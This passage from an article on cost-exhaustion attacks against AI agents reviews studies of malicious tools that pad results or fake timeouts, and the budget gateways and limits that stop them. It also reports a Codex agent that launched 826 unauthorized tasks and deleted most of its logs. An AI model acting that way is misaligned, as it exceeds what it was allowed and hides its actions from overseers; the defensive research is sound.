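Shorter histories don't stop a tool from requesting another call, so Zhang and colleagues also tested four limits at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The agent software checks these limits before it sends a tool's result to the model.

| What the software limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
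| Growth of the prompt between calls, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Consecutive steps that use tools | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The software also limits the prompt tokens in each step and the number of tool calls. The growth limit has a second condition for short prompts. At the moderate setting, the software stops a session if the prompt grows by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times its original length.

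The researchers replayed recordings of 41 attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at every setting. The growth limit usually acted first, often at the second step. Without it, the other limits still stopped the attacks, but they let 4 to 15 times as much through first for five of the six kinds of attack.

An attacker who knows about the growth limit can stay just below it. The other limits stopped all six recordings constructed to test this. The most expensive reached 10.5 cents against a limit of 10 cents, because the software adds up what the session has already spent and then blocks the next call, so it can't stop the call that exceeds the limit. The excess here was only half a cent, but one call with a very long prompt could exceed the limit by much more.

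The growth limit stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless sessions. A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, stopped none of them and also blocked all six kinds of attack. However, the ceiling acted only after 26% of the attack had got through, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth limit. It may be good enough for an operator who can tolerate a few extra cents per attack.

In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and the provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

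Few published MCP servers include such safeguards. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects, nearly all presumably written for servers or the connections to them, and found a relevant limit in 17. Only one limited cost. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a malicious server would leave the limit out anyway. When the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of the official Python library for MCP replied that the application running the agent should limit what goes back to the model. That seems right, since only that application has access to the whole transcript and the budget.

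### Budgets that a retry can't renew

A budget can fail if an agent gets a new one whenever it restarts. An attacker could cause an error, wait for the retry and use up the new budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this.

The system relies on a host, a program that the operator controls and the agent can't change, to track progress and spending, rather than on reports from the model or its tools. Every model request and tool call must pass through a gateway in the host. The gateway holds the credentials, so the agent can't go around it.

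Before the agent starts, the host loads a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks and lists the tools each may use. The agent decides how to do each subtask but can't add new ones. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the result in the company's own records. For a refund, it would check the order database rather than rely on a tool's message that the refund succeeded. The next subtask receives a budget only after this check. The host also replaces the finished subtask's conversation with a short summary of the facts, so padding doesn't carry over.

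Each subtask gets one token budget, which the gateway enforces as follows:

1. It counts the tokens in the next prompt and adds the longest answer the model is allowed to write.
2. It reserves that amount from the subtask's budget, or refuses to send the request if the budget is too small.
3. After the call, it charges the tokens the model actually used and returns the rest.
4. It checks the result before it lets the agent continue.

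Suppose a subtask has 60,000 tokens left, the next prompt has 20,000 and the answer can have up to 16,000. The gateway reserves 36,000. If the answer has only 1,000 tokens, the gateway deducts 21,000, which leaves 39,000. Now a malicious tool returns 30,000 tokens of padding. The next prompt would have 51,000 tokens, so the gateway would have to reserve 67,000. That is more than the subtask has left, so the gateway refuses the call and the provider never processes the padding.

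Reserving the maximum means that a subtask needs more in its account than it will spend. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the budget an honest run would have needed as

*Y* = the larger of (total tokens used) and (the highest value, over all calls, of tokens already used + tokens reserved for the next call)

They calculate *Y* for harmless practice runs, take a high value and adjust it using tasks they held back. The budget is the larger of that estimate and the amount reserved for the first call, plus 2%. The same estimate applies to every subtask of a given kind of work, such as airline bookings, so an attacker can still waste a fair amount on an easy subtask.

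If a subtask runs out of tokens or repeats itself without progress, the host stops it. It can then try again with a clean transcript that leaves out the suspicious material. These retries draw on a separate pool of 10% of the task's total tokens, with at most three attempts for the whole task. Nothing refills the pool, and restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't give it a new budget.

### Tests on customer service tasks

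Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but none of the new controls. They tried three attacks at four strengths each:

- The first added 128 KiB of repetitive text to the agent's context after a tool call, up to four times per task.
- The second padded one tool result with 64 to 512 KiB of text.
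- The third replaced one to four tool calls with false timeout errors that told the agent to try again.

These are the results at full strength with the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Attack | Tokens per task, ordinary agent | Tokens per task, with budgets | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Added context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
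| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The system worked best against the oversized result, where it cut token use by 77%. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the reduction was about 74%. A simple limit on the size of tool results might have achieved much of this, since half a megabyte of text is far more than a customer record needs. The researchers didn't test that limit alone.

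The results were less encouraging for added context, where the ordinary agent completed 57% of tasks and the protected one 43%. At that strength, the system lowered total token use, but dividing tokens by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task for the ordinary agent and about 495,000 for the protected one.

False errors used few extra tokens but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks. After four false errors, the ordinary agent completed 43% and the protected agent 48%, a difference too small to show an improvement. With DeepSeek, the protected agent did worse than the ordinary one at the highest attack strength.

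The tests probably understate how much the system could save in a longer attack. Each attack stopped after at most four additions or errors, whereas a real attacker could continue until something stopped the agent. But the tests included no attempts to get around the budgets, and an attacker who knew the rules might do better.

Without an attack, the system raised average token use by 0.2% with Qwen and lowered it by 1.4% with DeepSeek. On telephone company tasks, token use rose by 9% with Qwen. Chen and colleagues didn't measure added delay or the work of writing a plan for each kind of task. The need for a plan is also the main obstacle to using the system more widely, because a company can list the steps of a refund and check each in a database, but it can't do that for an open-ended research question or an unfamiliar software bug.

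### When a limit stops honest work

The main objection to hard limits is that they turn an expensive attack into a failed task. That outcome may suit an attacker who wants to disrupt a company. Limits can also stop long tasks when nobody is attacking.

Limits can stop legitimate work. In *Persistent Billable State*, the moderate limit of five consecutive tool-use steps interrupted all 60 harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the agent completed far fewer tasks under attack when the researchers turned off the recovery pool and let the budgets end the work.

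| Attack, all strengths combined | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Added context | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

Limits that suit one agent can also be useless for another. An ordinary OpenClaw request on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 19 cents in the Clawdrain tests, so Zhang and colleagues' moderate limit of 10 cents would have stopped it even without an attack. Operators have to base limits on records of the agent's normal work and revise them when the model or the tasks change.

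Limits that respond in stages can reduce the harm. The software could record a warning at half the budget, shorten old tool results at three quarters and stop only when the budget runs out. It can also apply a strict limit only when something else looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues changed their step limit to depend on how fast the transcript was growing. The new limit interrupted none of the 60 long tasks, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, they designed the new rule using those 60 tasks, so it might do less well on others.

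Separate allowances for each tool can keep one bad tool from ending the whole task. If a document search has used up its 20 calls, the agent can lose access to that search and continue with its other tools. Tools from the same server should share an allowance, because one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks sends the agent from tool to tool on a server the attacker controls. Separate allowances don't help when the task can't continue without the tool that has reached its limit.

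Checkpoints can raise an agent's spending limit as it makes progress. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 tasks under a fixed limit of 10 cents, and again under a limit that could rise to 13 and then 16 cents after the software had verified certain steps. The agent completed 13 tasks with the fixed limit and 22 with the rising one. In all nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted, the agent had already reached nine of the ten milestones.

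In that example, a limit set slightly too low wasted money, but this doesn't show that checkpoints help. The researchers point out that the rising limit allowed more spending, and a fixed limit of 16 cents might have done as well. Caching may also have affected the comparison, because eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed limit ran first. In principle, checkpoints have an advantage over a higher fixed limit, because an agent stuck in a loop can't unlock the extra money. But they need a reliable test of progress, since a malicious tool can easily falsely report that the work is going well.

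If no program can check the work, a person can decide whether the agent should continue. When the task reaches its spending limit, the agent software should pause, save its work, and show what the task has cost, what the agent has produced and which tool spent the most. Without these details, the person has little basis for approving more spending. The limit has to be high enough to keep requests rare, so that people still read them. If nobody is available, the task waits, which is usually better than paying for useless calls.

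With hard limits, an attacker can therefore still cause delays and failures, but can't run up an unlimited bill. It is reasonable to set a flexible limit for each task and a hard one for the account, because a single failed task is usually a smaller loss than an unlimited charge.

### From request limits to spending caps

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has moved towards this view. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers attacks that make a language model application do too much work. It recommends timeouts and limits on input size, requests per user, queued actions and total actions. It describes denial of wallet but doesn't list a spending cap among its defences.

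OWASP (2026) replaced that list with a new edition on August 3, moving unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry emphasizes that attackers can cause expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, and says that counting requests is no longer enough. It calls for token-based limits, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the breakers should limit loops, how deeply an agent can call itself, and how many operations one request can start.

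The higher rank isn't evidence that such attacks have become common. For the first time, OWASP compared its list with 7,714 recorded incidents, but Invicti says a vote among practitioners still determines three quarters of each risk's score.

OWASP's advice to cap spending is useful only if the cap stops the agent. Many products offer budgets that only send an alert. Bertram (2026) uses both kinds of control in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*. A token limit in Microsoft Azure's gateway acts on requests before they reach the model, while budget alerts warn the owner before the end of the month. He also recommends limits on steps and retries in the agent's own code, and a circuit breaker for each tool. LiteLLM's proxy can also enforce budgets for the people and programs that use it.

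A gateway can limit only the requests that pass through it. If an agent has a second credential, or a tool makes its own calls to a paid service, the operator needs a separate limit on those requests. The agent also must not be able to change its own limit, so the operator can't keep the setting in a file the agent can edit.

A prepaid balance may not cap spending if the account refills automatically. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*). His account charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out (Churchill, 2026, *The token wallet that refilled itself*). With automatic refills turned off, the agent would have stopped when the first balance was gone.

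### Runaway bills outside the laboratory

Jenkins's agent wasn't under attack, and neither were the agents that ran up the larger bills companies and individuals have described. The largest bill came from an OpenAI Codex agent that used an estimated $78,000 in tokens in July 2026, according to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026). With no spending cap or alerts in place, it started 826 unauthorized tasks from a single prompt and deleted most of its logs. A cap on each task would have left the number of tasks unlimited, so the account needed a cap too.

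Another case involved an agent that a financial services company used to correct errors in its accounts. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the case to a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. When the agent came across a damaged record, its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem, made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

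That is at least 250 calls a minute, at an average of about $3.30 each. Each minute cost over $800, so an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it within minutes. A limit of ten calls a minute would have cut the hour's bill to about $2,000, and a limit of 20 attempts per record to less than $70. There was no malicious text, so filtering for it would not have helped.

A token limit would not have stopped another accident. In May 2026, an agent scanning DN42, a hobbyist network, rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent's owner was billed $6,531 for 24 hours, although a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The charges came from the cloud account, so the agent needed a limit there, either on spending or on the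 size and number of servers it could rent without approval.

Someone who steals a credential for a model provider can also run up a large bill, but this isn't an attack on an agent. The thief sends requests directly to the provider, so limits in the victim's agent software don't apply. To cap the spending, either the provider has to enforce the limit or the credential has to work only through the victim's gateway. A thief who gets an administrator's credential may be able to raise the limits. OWASP's 2025 entry lists an incident at the software company Sourcegraph that involved manipulated usage limits and denial of service.

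There seems to be no well-documented public case of someone deliberately driving another person's working agent into runaway spending. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how common such attacks are or what would motivate them. Wasting a stranger's tokens earns an attacker nothing directly, unlike stealing credentials that can be sold, so the likelier motives are extortion, rivalry or spite. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that these attacks are rare, because a victim whose agent returned correct answers might see only a higher bill and blame a bug. The accidental cases show that this explanation is often reasonable. To tell an attack from a bug, the operator would need a record of each tool's replies and what the agent did after receiving them.
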